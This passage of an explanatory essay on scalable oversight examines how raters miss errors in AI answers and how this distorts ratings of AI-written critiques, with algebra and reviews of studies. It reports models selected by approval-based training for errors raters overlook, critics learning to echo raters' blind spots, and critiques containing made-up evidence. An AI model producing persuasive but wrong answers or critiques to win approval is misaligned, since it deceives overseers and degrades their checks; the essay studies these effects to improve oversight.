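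The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Hosking and colleagues combined several crowdworkers' judgements of each output by taking the most common one, so an error that only one person spotted usually wasn't counted. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. But both problems apply to every row, so they can't easily explain why the gap widens as the tone becomes more assertive.

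Another experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the output irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression and let it guide their answers to specific questions. If so, an assertive answer would make a good first impression, and the rater would look less hard for mistakes.

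The models in that study date from 2023, but later work has found similar effects. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations increased people's trust in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from an AI that was right exactly half the time. They accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer.

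That study reports *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. When half of all answers are wrong,

false trust = a / (a + 1 − b).

False trust therefore rises only if raters' acceptance of wrong answers grows faster than their acceptance of right ones. It was highest when participants saw an explanation that argued only for the answer, and lowest when they saw points for and against. One-sided explanations made it harder for participants to tell wrong answers from right ones, beyond making them more likely to accept any answer.

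### Readers who repair the answer

Readers often fill gaps in an argument without noticing. This is usually helpful. In the olympiad proof that left out a reason why two roots differ, a good reader supplies the reason and moves on. But the same habit can lead readers to accept a step that nothing could justify, such as the reversed inequality in R1's proof.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe this habit in three evaluators who judged answers to 23 questions from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The evaluators worked in three rounds, starting with detailed rating scales and ending with a simple form for reporting errors. Two other researchers then compared the evaluators' scores and comments with the answers. They concluded that fluent, well-organised answers led evaluators to fill in gaps, resolve contradictions and treat speculation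 as reasonable elaboration.

The questions in the last round were about things that don't exist. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, but still listed changes. None of the evaluators objected. Readers can make sense of such an answer by assuming that the list describes something related, such as UNESCO's other work on the subject, but then they are grading a better answer than the one Gemini gave.

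Evaluators also differed over what an answer needed to contain. One question asked for help planning a journey to a meeting. One evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance because it had no train timetable, another noticed the same omission but gave a middling score, and the third gave full marks without comment. The third evaluator may have mentally filled in the timetable or not noticed it was missing, and the score doesn't show which.

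The main weakness of this evidence is that Oliveira and colleagues inferred what evaluators were thinking from what the evaluators wrote and left out. They report no false acceptance rate, and everyone involved was a communication researcher at one Portuguese university. The evaluators also found the work exhausting, so some of what looks like generous reading may have been fatigue. A study could separate the two by asking raters to restate the argument before judging it. If a rater's version includes a step missing from the answer, the rater has repaired the argument.

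### A few quick checks

Raters rarely check everything, and the checks they choose determine which errors get through. The programming raters in the pilot by Wen and colleagues relied on two or three simple inputs. If a program fails on a share f of all inputs and a rater tries k inputs at random, it passes every one with probability

(1 − f)^k.

Where a rater checks matters more than how many checks they make. The leap-year program, which gets three years in every 400 wrong, passes three random tests 97.8% of the time. A rater would have to try 93 random years for an even chance of catching the error, but a rater who knows the rule about centuries needs only one test, the year 2100.

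The formula also shows that something other than luck helped wrong programs pass raters' tests in Wen and colleagues' study. One wrong program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the full test set but passed all four tests that a rater wrote, and the rater was 100% confident that it was correct. If the rater's tests had been drawn at random from the full set, the chance of the program passing all four would have been 0.268⁴, or about 1 in 200. People tend to write small, simple inputs whose outputs they can work out by hand, and the model's training had rewarded programs for passing this kind of test.

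Raters use different quick checks for prose. The evaluators in the Portuguese study tended to look for familiar names and key terms, and they took length and the number of references as signs of quality. Some rated answers highly even though their links were dead or irrelevant. Raters can count references in a few seconds, but reading them can take an hour. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs, which left very little time to look anything up.

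### Missing knowledge

Sometimes a rater doesn't know enough to recognise an error, and more time helps only if they know what to look up. Someone who has never heard of 2-nonenal, for example, will not notice that a critic has confused it with nonanal.

But lack of knowledge explains less of the evidence so far than one might expect. The answers to the reading questions were in the passage, so raters needed no outside knowledge. Hosking and colleagues are language-model researchers with no special expertise in product descriptions or how-to guides, yet they found several times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did. The more likely explanation is that they took more care.

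Expertise doesn't prevent false acceptance either. The olympiad-level judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* overlooked errors, and experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026) caught only 44% of the planted errors. None of these studies had experts and non-experts judge the same answers under the same time limit, so we can't tell how much raters' accuracy depends on knowledge and how much on care.

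### Rare errors

Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Airport screeners and radiologists face this problem because almost every bag or scan they check is clear. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one.

Rating AI answers could work in the same way. If a model is nearly always right, a rater has good reason to expect the next answer to be right too. The rater also has less financial reason to check. Wen and colleagues paid their reading raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a mistaken one. At those rates, if half of the answers are wrong, a rater who accepts everything without checking earns an average of $2.25 per question, and perfect checking would add 75 cents. If only 2% are wrong, the same rater averages $2.97, and perfect checking would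 add 3 cents.

The rarity of wrong answers can't explain the false acceptances in that study, however, because the researchers deliberately balanced correct and incorrect answers in most of their sample. The 2026 study of false trust also used an AI that was wrong half the time. If the psychology of visual search carries over to proofs and programs, raters of a more accurate model would miss a larger share of its errors than these studies found. This is a guess, since reading an argument is quite unlike scanning a picture. An experiment could test it by mixing the same wrong answers into batches with different shares of correct ones.

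### Errors that survive because raters approved them

The mistake in the leap-year program is hard to find only because century years are rare. Training on human approval can also make errors hard to find. When a model produces several wrong answers, only the ones that raters accept earn a reward, so after enough training, most of the remaining errors are ones that raters miss.

A small constructed example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers have obvious errors, which raters accept 20% of the time, and half have well-hidden errors, which they accept 80% of the time. The overall false acceptance rate is 50%. Now suppose training makes each kind more or less common in proportion to how often raters accept it. The obvious errors shrink to a fifth of the wrong answers and the hidden ones grow to four-fifths, and the rate becomes

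0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%.

The raters are exactly as good as before at spotting either kind, and the model needn't intend to fool anyone.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues helps separate selection from other effects of training. They trained the models again but rewarded only true correctness, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions. More answers were correct, and false acceptance rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. On reading questions, raters were often unsure about the model's explanations, because the training had not made those explanations persuasive. On programs, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

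The control is also relevant to the dispute over the shortened passages. If it used the same shortened text, then the missing text alone can't explain the large rise in false acceptance, and the reward for convincing answers must have contributed. But the result that Chandna and colleagues obtained with full passages shows that selection for hidden errors competes with selection for correct answers. Raters usually approve of correct answers too, so a model that can find the correct answer has an easier way to earn approval. Selection for hidden errors should be strongest on problems that the model can't solve and the rater can't check.

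The distinction affects how much a second rater helps. If two raters each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 16% will get past both. That may be roughly true of errors that are subtle by chance. But errors that have survived training on approval have already got past people with similar habits, or a reward model that imitates them. A second rater who tries the same simple inputs or trusts the same confident tone will tend to miss the same errors and agree on the wrong verdict.

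## How a wrong verdict on the answer distorts the rating of the critique

When raters all miss the same error in an answer, a critique that points it out looks wrong to all of them, so averaging their ratings doesn't cancel the mistake. Simple algebra shows how far this mistake can shift a critic's score and when it ranks a worse critic above a better one.

### A rater who checks only the verdict

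Suppose a rater ignores a critique's reasons and approves it whenever its verdict matches their own. For now, we consider only incorrect answers. The rater accepts a share *a* of these, and a critic flags a share *s* as incorrect, so *s* is the score the critic deserves. Suppose also that the rater's misses and the critic's misses are unrelated.

The critic wins approval when both reject the answer, with probability s(1 − a), and when both accept it, with probability (1 − s)a. Its measured score is therefore

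s(1 − a) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − 2a).

| Critic | True score s | Measured, a = 0.3 | Measured, a = 0.5 | Measured, a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

When the rater accepts 30% of incorrect answers, the gap between the careful and middling critics shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16. At 50%, every critic scores 0.50, so the ratings can't be used to tell which is better. At 60%, the order reverses, and the critic that never finds anything comes first. Rates of 30% and 60% are both plausible, since raters in the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues accepted between 30% and 70% of wrong answers.

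Collecting more ratings helps only when *a* is below one half. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so if the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16, detecting it takes at least six times as many. When *a* is above one half, more ratings make the researcher more confident in the wrong order. A researcher who knew *a* could solve the formula for *s*, but most studies of critiques don't measure *a*.

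### Correct answers and false alarms

Critics also have to leave correct answers alone. Let *t* be the share of correct answers that a critic calls correct, and *b* the share that the rater wrongly rejects. The same reasoning gives a measured score of b + t(1 − 2b) on correct answers. If incorrect answers make up a share *p* of the batch, the overall score is

p[a + s(1 − 2a)] + (1 − p)[b + t(1 − 2b)].

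This matters because a critic that finds more errors usually raises more false alarms too. Suppose half the answers are incorrect, and the careful critic wrongly flags a fifth of the correct ones (*t* = 0.8), while the middling critic flags none of them (*t* = 1). The careful critic still has the higher true score, 0.85 against 0.75. But a rater with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 gives both critics 0.70. If *a* rises to 0.4, the careful critic's score drops to 0.66, below the middling critic's, which stays at 0.70.

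So the order can reverse well before raters accept half of the incorrect answers. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, catching an error in one more incorrect answer raises the critic's expected approval by 1 − 2a = 0.4, while avoiding one more false alarm on a correct answer raises it by 1 − 2b = 0.8. Raters who accept answers too easily therefore favour critics that report fewer errors.

With this rater, a perfect critic would score only 0.80, the rater's own accuracy on the batch. A critic that copied all of the rater's verdicts, including the mistakes, would score 1.00.

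### Errors that the rater can't see

Few critics copy their raters outright, but many miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. Consider 40 incorrect answers, 30 with obvious errors and 10 with hidden ones. The table shows how many answers in each group the rater rejects and how many each of two critics flags. Within each group, the misses of the rater and the critics are unrelated.

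| | Obvious errors (30) | Hidden errors (10) | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | 27 | 1 | | |
| Careful critic | 27 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Middling critic | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

As in the first example, the rater accepts 12 of the 40, or 30%, the careful critic finds 90% of the errors, and the middling critic finds 50%. But the middling critic now scores higher, because it approves all ten answers with hidden errors and the rater agrees with it on nine of them. The careful critic loses most of its points on these ten answers, where it is most useful.

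A study that reports only the average false acceptance rate can't rule this out. Saunders and colleagues similarly warn that their own measures of answer quality are especially doubtful if raters miss flaws systematically rather than independently.

### When the critique shows the rater the error

The discussion so far has assumed that the rater's verdict stays fixed. That assumption is unfair to a critique like B in the aquarium example, which can change the rater's mind.

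Let *c* be the probability that a critique that flags an incorrect answer convinces a rater who had accepted it. The critic then gains another s × a × c, and its score on incorrect answers becomes

a + s(1 − 2a + ac).

With a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the careful critic scores 0.69 and the middling one 0.65. They are again in the right order, but the gap between them is only a tenth of the true one. In general, the order is right when c is greater than 2 − 1/a. A rater who accepts 60% of incorrect answers therefore has to recognise the error in more than a third of the cases where a critique points it out, and a rater who accepts 80% in more than three-quarters.

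Part of the distortion remains even if the rater always recognises an error once it is pointed out (c = 1). The critic that approves everything still scores 0.60 when a = 0.6, because its critiques give the rater no reason to recheck the answer.

Showing the critiques side by side, as McAleese and colleagues did, reduces this problem. Suppose one critique names the error and another calls the answer correct. A rater who learns of the error from the first will also mark down the second, so the right critique wins with probability 1 − a + ac. For a = 0.6 and c = 0.5 that is 70%, compared with 40% if the rater never reconsiders. The right critique wins more than half the time if c exceeds 1 − 1/(2a), which is half the threshold for separate ratings.

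The size of *c* must vary with how easily the rater can check the claimed error. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of how large it is in practice. In the study, 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, answered multiple-choice exam questions alone, after seeing two other people's answers, or after seeing two answers and two critiques of those answers.

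On high-school maths, average accuracy was 66.3% for people working alone, 82.5% for people who saw two answers, and 90.6% for people who also saw critiques. Part of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among five people working alone, which takes about as much effort as the full procedure, reached 81.8%. But critiques improved average accuracy on all five exams, by about 2 to 8 points over seeing only the answers.

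Critiques written by AI helped less consistently. The same annotators judged answers from two 2024 Qwen2.5 models on maths and English questions that most of the annotators found too hard. Adding the model's critiques changed their accuracy by between -3 and +8 points. With the larger model, maths accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.3% and English accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%.

These results make it likely that *c* is above zero, but they don't give its value. Wen, Lou and colleagues measured whether people chose the right option in the end, not how many switched from a wrong option because of a critique. The annotators also didn't rate the critiques.

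### When the critique is wrong and convincing

A critique can also persuade a rater to reject a correct answer. Suppose a critique claims an error in a correct answer, and let *d* be the probability that it convinces a rater who had rightly accepted the answer. Raters then approve the false alarm with probability b + (1 − b)d. For b = 0.1 and d = 0.5, they approve 55% of false alarms.

One program in the appendix to McAleese and colleagues' paper encrypts and decrypts a message. Their critic flagged the name under which the program imports a library, and also flagged that the program discards an authentication tag. The second objection is sound, since without the tag the program can't check whether anyone has altered the message. But the researchers note that at least one problem in this critique is made up. A contractor who doesn't know the library will have trouble telling which comment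 to believe, because both are specific, technical and equally confident in tone.

The ratings alone can't show whether a critique corrected the rater or misled them, because in both cases the rater accepts an answer, reads the critique, changes their verdict and approves the critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. A high rate of changed verdicts is therefore evidence that the critic is persuasive, but determining whether it is helpful requires a reference verdict.

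A critique can also persuade a rater to accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected. If it succeeds with probability *e*, the score on incorrect answers is

s(1 − a + ac) + (1 − s)[a + (1 − a)e].

In the earlier case with a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the order of the critics reverses again once *e* passes 0.25.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* offers some evidence on *e*, because an explanation that argues for an answer works much like a critique that calls it correct. Its participants were high-school graduates judging answers to science problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. The reported accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 53% of incorrect answers with no explanation and 58% with an explanation in the answer's favour, which would make *e* about 0.11. Acceptance of correct answers rose much more, from 61% to 75%. Each group had only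 25 people, who judged four incorrect answers each, so the five-point rise for incorrect answers could easily be chance.

An AI's mistaken praise may be harder to notice than its mistaken criticism. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants checked an AI's judgments of whether student work met each item of a marking rubric. They found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but harder to notice the mistake when it wrongly marked an item as satisfied.

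Explanations don't always mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested AI-supported fact-checking with explanations that identified the relevant evidence and how it bore on the verdict. People who saw these explanations didn't rely on wrong advice any more than people who saw none. Quoting the evidence may make a bad argument easier to spot, although, according to the same study, a critic could mislead people by quoting selectively.

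Model raters can be persuaded too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested remedies on ten models that judge answers to questions involving images. Telling the models to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first raised it by 13%, both compared with judging from explanations alone. The effects varied considerably between models, and people may respond differently.

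### Testing the model

Real raters don't follow this model exactly. They weigh a critique's reasons, tone and length as well as its verdict, and many rating forms use a scale rather than a yes or no. A direct test would compare ratings of the same critiques with and without the reference verdict, using either the same people twice or two similar groups. No such experiment with human raters appears to have been published.

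McAleese and colleagues come fairly close to testing this. Their contractors agreed with each other more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. But the description may not explain the whole difference, because one set of ratings covered programs with planted errors and the other covered ordinary model-written code. Alazraki and colleagues told their raters whether each answer was right or wrong, so there are no ratings made without that information to compare against.

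The closest experiment used AI models rather than people as raters. For *CRITICEVAL*, a benchmark of how well models critique answers, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four models to score critiques with and without a reference critique that human experts had reviewed. They then correlated these scores with those of three human experts, on a scale where 100 means identical rankings.

| Model rater | With reference critique | Without it |
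|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 36.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

Without a reference critique, three of the four models agreed much less with the experts' rankings of the critiques, as we would expect if the models had missed errors in the answers. But a reference critique supplies the reasons as well as the verdict, and the models are several generations old, so the drops may differ in size for people or current models.

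In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) measured a reversal in a related field. They compared two methods for highlighting the words that most influenced a reading-comprehension model. Participants saw a question, a passage and the highlighted words, and tried to predict the model's answer, even if it was wrong. A better explanation should make the prediction easier.

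One model was right about 75% of the time. The other usually failed, because the researchers had trained it to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. Without highlighting, participants predicted the failing model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time, because they relied on what they believed to be right.

| Share of the model's answers predicted correctly | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
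|---|---|---|
| Mostly accurate model | 84% | 79% |
| Mostly inaccurate model | 58% | 69% |

Integrated gradients did best with the accurate model. With the inaccurate model, where participants' own beliefs did not help them, plain gradients did best, by 11 points. A researcher who had tested only the accurate model would have recommended integrated gradients.

The parallel with critiques is loose because the participants' beliefs about the answers were often correct, and they were predicting a model's behaviour rather than rating its explanations. But González and colleagues showed that participants' own views of the answer can determine which kind of explanation performs best.

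### Two findings that could mean two things

Lan and colleagues report that models write worse critiques when the answer is better. Across the models they tested, critiques averaged 5.14 out of 10 for low-quality answers, 4.76 for medium-quality answers and 4.66 for high-quality answers. They attribute this to the kinds of error in the answers. Annotators classed 75% of the errors in low-quality answers as obvious and 9% as subtle, while in high-quality answers they classed 20% as obvious and 48% as subtle.

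Models may well be bad at finding subtle errors, but false acceptance could produce a similar trend. GPT-4 scored each critique against a reference that GPT-4-turbo had drafted and human experts had corrected. If the experts overlooked a subtle error, a critique that named it would look mistaken. In the simple model, the score of a critic that finds 70% of errors everywhere falls from 0.66 where a = 0.1 to 0.54 where a = 0.4.

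The bias could also hide a trend. Rater error pulls every critic's score towards 0.50, from above or below. A critic that finds only 30% of errors scores 0.34 where a = 0.1 and 0.46 where a = 0.4, so it seems to do better on the harder answers.

The classification of errors doesn't settle the matter, because annotators can only classify errors they notice, so the errors hardest to spot are missing from the figures. Lan and colleagues also define a subtle error as one that is hard to critique, which makes the explanation partly circular. The maths and coding tasks should be more reliable, because GPT-4-turbo had the true answers when it drafted those references. A decline within those tasks would be better evidence that the critics really struggle.

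The other finding comes from Saunders and colleagues, who had labelers look for flaws in summaries written by models of varying ability. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. The better models may have written more flawless summaries, or their flaws may have been harder to find.

The percentages alone don't establish whether fewer answers were flawed or labelers missed more of the flawed ones. Suppose labelers never reject a flawless answer. The share of answers with no flaw found is then 1 − *p*(1 − *a*), where *p* is the share that really have a flaw and *a* is the fraction of those that labelers miss. Take the two shares with no flaw found as exactly 15% and 30%. If labelers always miss 10% of flawed answers, the flawed share fell from 94% to 78%. But if 94% of answers were flawed in both cases, the labelers'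 miss rate rose from 10% to 26%. Both changes probably happened to some extent, since labelers in the same study found more flaws when they had AI-written critiques to help them.

The same ambiguity affects the study's ratings of critiques. The researchers had models critique their own answers and reported how often labelers found the critiques helpful, both for all answers and for only those in which the labelers had found a flaw themselves. The restricted rate avoids penalising a critique for pointing out a flaw that the labeler missed, but it also leaves out the cases where the labeler would have learned something new from the critique.

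Larger models wrote more helpful critiques even when the researchers counted all answers. A labeler who sees no flaw in an answer has to reject every critique of it. If labelers never changed their minds, they could have approved critiques of less than 70% of the best models' answers, compared with over 85% for the weakest models. Since the larger models scored higher despite this bias, their critiques were probably better, unless they were merely more persuasive.

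### Critics trained on these ratings

In training, a distorted score becomes a distorted incentive. Suppose a critic believes that an answer is incorrect with probability *q*, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the rater approves its verdict. Flagging the answer earns q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b on average, and calling it correct earns qa + (1 − q)(1 − b). As long as *a* and *b* are below one half, flagging pays only if

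q > (1 − 2b) / [(1 − 2a) + (1 − 2b)].

With a perfect rater, the critic should flag an answer when it is more than 50% sure the answer is wrong. That threshold rises to 67% with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and to 89% if a is 0.45 instead. If a is above 0.5, calling the answer correct scores better even when the critic is certain it is wrong. Critiques that help the rater see the error reduce this effect. With a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, flagging gets the higher score again, but only when the critic is more than 89% sure.

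The false acceptance rate depends on the kind of error, and a capable critic can learn which errors raters tend to miss. It would keep flagging obvious errors, which raters also see, but start approving nearly correct answers. Its average ratings could go on rising while it became less useful on the answers where raters most need help.

The critic that McAleese and colleagues trained did become more cautious in one respect. Before the researchers added a search procedure to lengthen its critiques, its claims were right more often than ChatGPT's, but it also left out more, and its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less comprehensive. This fits the threshold, but a simpler explanation is that contractors had instructions to prefer critiques without nitpicks, which would reward caution even if raters never missed anything.

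In most of that training data, the contractors had planted an error in the program and so knew what a critique should find. In an automated evaluation by GPT-4, critics trained only on ratings of unaltered code did far worse, both on planted errors and on errors that people had found in ordinary model-written code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed more without a known error to refer to, and that this produced a worse reward model.

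The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' mistakes, because unaltered programs also contain fewer severe errors to learn from. Disagreement between raters also reveals only some of their mistakes, since raters who overlook the same error agree with each other.

As a side effect, planting errors taught the critic to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. The choice of errors caused this, not false acceptance, but it shows that a critic can stop reporting whole types of error when training gives it little incentive to look for them.

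Critics that learn by imitation can pick up raters' blind spots without any reward. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs on critiques that labelers had written, and acknowledge that such a model is unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written. On summaries, their models were also better at telling which answers were flawed than at pointing out the flaws. If labelers can describe only the flaws they notice, their critiques give a model few examples of how to describe the others.

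A developer may then give the trained critic to raters as an assistant. If the critic has learned to approve whatever raters approve, it will agree with them when they accept a wrong answer, and the next round of ratings will repeat the same mistakes, now supported by what looks like an independent opinion.

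## Telling raters whether the answer is correct

A rater who accepts a wrong answer also misjudges the critiques of it, so one remedy is to tell the rater whether the answer is correct. Alazraki and colleagues highlighted each answer in green if its final number was right and in red if it was wrong, and then had people score critiques of it.

### Green answers and red answers

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and the answers from Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model from Meta. Seven other models, none newer than 2024, first read eight worked examples, then explained whether each answer was correct and gave a verdict. In some prompts the examples showed only correct answers, in others they added a wrong answer to each question, and in others they also explained what was wrong with it.

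The researchers picked 300 of the resulting critiques at random, 100 for each kind of prompt, and four machine learning experts scored them as poor (0), fair (1) or good (2). The experts worked from a sheet of 100 answers with three critiques beside each. The order of the critiques changed from row to row so that raters could not learn which column belonged to which method. The researchers told them to consider only whether a critique correctly identified the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and to ignore its length, so two critiques that made the same key points should get the same score even if one was much shorter.

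| Examples in the prompt | Average score for critiques (0–2) | Accuracy of verdicts (F1, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.68 | 63 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 0.98 | 69 |
| Correct and wrong answers, with explanations | 1.01 | 64 |

The last column shows the seven models' average results on all the GSM8K answers. F1 measures how well a model's verdicts matched the reference verdicts.

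Critiques improved when the prompt included wrong answers, but explaining the mistakes made almost no further difference. The gap of 0.03 is too small to distinguish from chance, which typically shifts the difference between two averages of 100 critiques by about 0.12 if raters use all three scores about equally often. The paper also calls these critiques high-quality, although an average of 1 is only "fair". The researchers wrote in the first version's abstract that people scored the two kinds equally highly, but they left this claim out of the abstract of the published version, *No Need for Explanations*.

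The two columns together suggest that the raters probably weighed each critique's reasons, instead of only comparing its verdict with the colour. If all four had only compared verdicts with colours, critiques from prompts with explanations should have scored about the same as critiques from prompts with only correct answers, because their verdicts were about equally accurate. The critiques from prompts with explanations scored much higher. This is weak evidence, since the verdicts in the sample of 300 may have been better or worse than those in the whole set.

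The first version of the paper, which describes the colours, gives no figure for agreement between the raters. There was no comparison group, so the benefit of the colours is also unknown, but it may well have been small. The raters were machine learning experts, who can check grade-school arithmetic. If they would have accepted only 5% of the wrong answers without the colours, the colours preserved at most a tenth of the gap between a good critic and a bad one. Raters who accept more wrong answers would benefit more from the colours.

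### Three critiques of one answer

The paper prints three critiques of a real answer to the aquarium problem. That answer uses x for the number of fish in each aquarium and never solves for x, which makes it cruder than the constructed answer that stops at 14.

| Examples in the prompt | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | Correct | The answer uses the difference in snails properly and arrives at 14 fish in each aquarium. |
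| Correct and wrong answers | Incorrect | The answer treats x as the number of fish but never does the final calculation. |
| Correct and wrong answers, with explanations | Incorrect | The answer gives no number and instead repeats the line that introduces x. It also doesn't explain how it reflects the conditions in the problem. |

The critique with the verdict "correct" contains made-up evidence, because the number 14 appears nowhere in the answer. A rater who sees the answer marked in red will discard that critique at once. The colour doesn't help the rater choose between the other two critiques, both of which Alazraki and colleagues consider accurate. The rater has to read the answer to check whether it really repeats itself.

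This example also shows that some of the errors were easy to notice. Most raters would see, even without a red highlight, that an answer to "how many fish?" doesn't give a number.

### What a colour leaves open

Green means only that the final number is right. Suppose an answer to the aquarium problem says that the difference in snails is 28, that one aquarium has 4 snails, and that there are therefore 28 / 4 = 7 fish in each. The 7 is correct, but the method makes no sense. A rater who trusts the colour will mistake a critique that points this out for a false alarm, and will accept one that praises the reasoning.

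Alazraki and colleagues applied a stricter standard elsewhere in the same paper, to PRM800K, a dataset of competition problems with a human verdict on each step of the answer. They counted an answer as incorrect if any step had an error. A highlight based on that rule would turn the 28 / 4 answer red.

Red has a different weakness. It shows that something is wrong but not what, so raters may give undeserved credit to a critique like C, which has the right verdict but a false reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about research on AI oversight in *FindTheFlaws*. Most studies test whether judges correctly decide that a solution is flawed, but far fewer test whether the judges found the real flaw. If judges miss the real flaw, there is less reason to expect the method to work on other problems.

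A small extension of the earlier algebra shows how much this can matter. Suppose a critic flags a share *s* of the incorrect answers and gives a true reason for a share *g* of those it flags. A rater who knows that the answers are wrong always approves a true reason, and lets a false one pass with probability *m*. The critic's score is then

s[g + (1 − g)m].

For example, an eager critic might flag 90% of incorrect answers and give a true reason for 60% of those it flags, while an exact critic flags 70% and gives a true reason for 90% of those. The exact critic correctly explains more of the errors, 63% against 54%. But if raters accept half of the false reasons, the eager critic scores 0.72 and the exact critic about 0.67. The eager critic scores higher whenever *m*, the share of false reasons that raters accept, exceeds 0.31. A study could estimate *m* by mixing in critiques with reasons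 known to be false and measuring the share that raters approve.

### A worked solution

A worked solution helps with both problems. In the aquarium example, it would show that 32 − 4 is 28, which refutes critique C, and it would include the last division, which confirms critique B. It would also reveal the mistake in the answer that divides by the number of snails.

The rater still has to compare the answer with the solution, and the two may use different methods. If the solution uses the equation 4x = 28, the total of 14 fish never appears in it, so a rater who finds 14 in the answer has to work out whether it is a mistake or a legitimate step in another method.

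In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), analysts with finance degrees disagreed fairly often even though they had worked solutions in front of them. They judged 1,200 answers that six models had written to maths and finance questions. Three analysts rated each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and were told to mark the whole answer incorrect if any part was wrong. All three gave the same verdict only 54% of the time. The researchers dropped answers with no majority verdict or a majority of "not sure" verdicts, which made up 5% of the maths answers and 16% of the finance answers.

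Those figures slightly overstate the conflict, because one "not sure" is enough to break unanimity. The study also had no comparison group without the solutions, so it doesn't show how much they helped. But it shows that a correct solution doesn't make every verdict obvious, at least in a field such as accounting, where part of an answer can be debatable.

### What a reference does for AI judges

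Krumdick and colleagues compared AI judges with and without a reference answer. The judges were given a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. They had either no reference, an answer they had written themselves, or one written by a person. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a judge as undecided if it changed its choice.

They measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

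κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, then 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8.

| Judge | Could the judge answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
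| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it couldn't answer itself, it agreed poorly with people. Given a human-written reference, it agreed with them nearly as well as it did on questions it could answer. An overall average would hide this, because a strong judge can answer most of the questions. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped when that answer was right, but when it was wrong, the judge was comparing other answers with an incorrect one.

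Human-written references also reduced the judges' tendency to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

Krumdick and colleagues emphasise that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, judges better with human-written references than GPT-4o does with references it wrote itself. The better references made up for the weaker judge when the models graded one answer at a time (0.63 against 0.52), but not when they compared two (0.56 against 0.64).

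The AI judges do more than measure how similar each answer is to the reference. Simple programs that picked whichever answer was closer to the reference in wording or meaning reached at most 0.38, while the worst AI judge reached 0.50. A wrong answer that closely follows the reference until the last line will still be very similar to it.

All these judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more of the questions unaided. The problem then arises on harder questions, for which references are also harder to write. Even for this study, each finance question took about an hour to create, and the researchers had every reference solution verified at least twice.

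### The place where the answer goes wrong

A rater could also be given an answer with its errors already marked. *FindTheFlaws* is a group of five datasets covering medicine, maths, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a strictly logical grammar. Each contains long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with the errors in the reasoning. If an expert has noted that the aquarium answer reports the total as the number in each aquarium, a rater can recognise that B is right and C is wrong without solving the problem.

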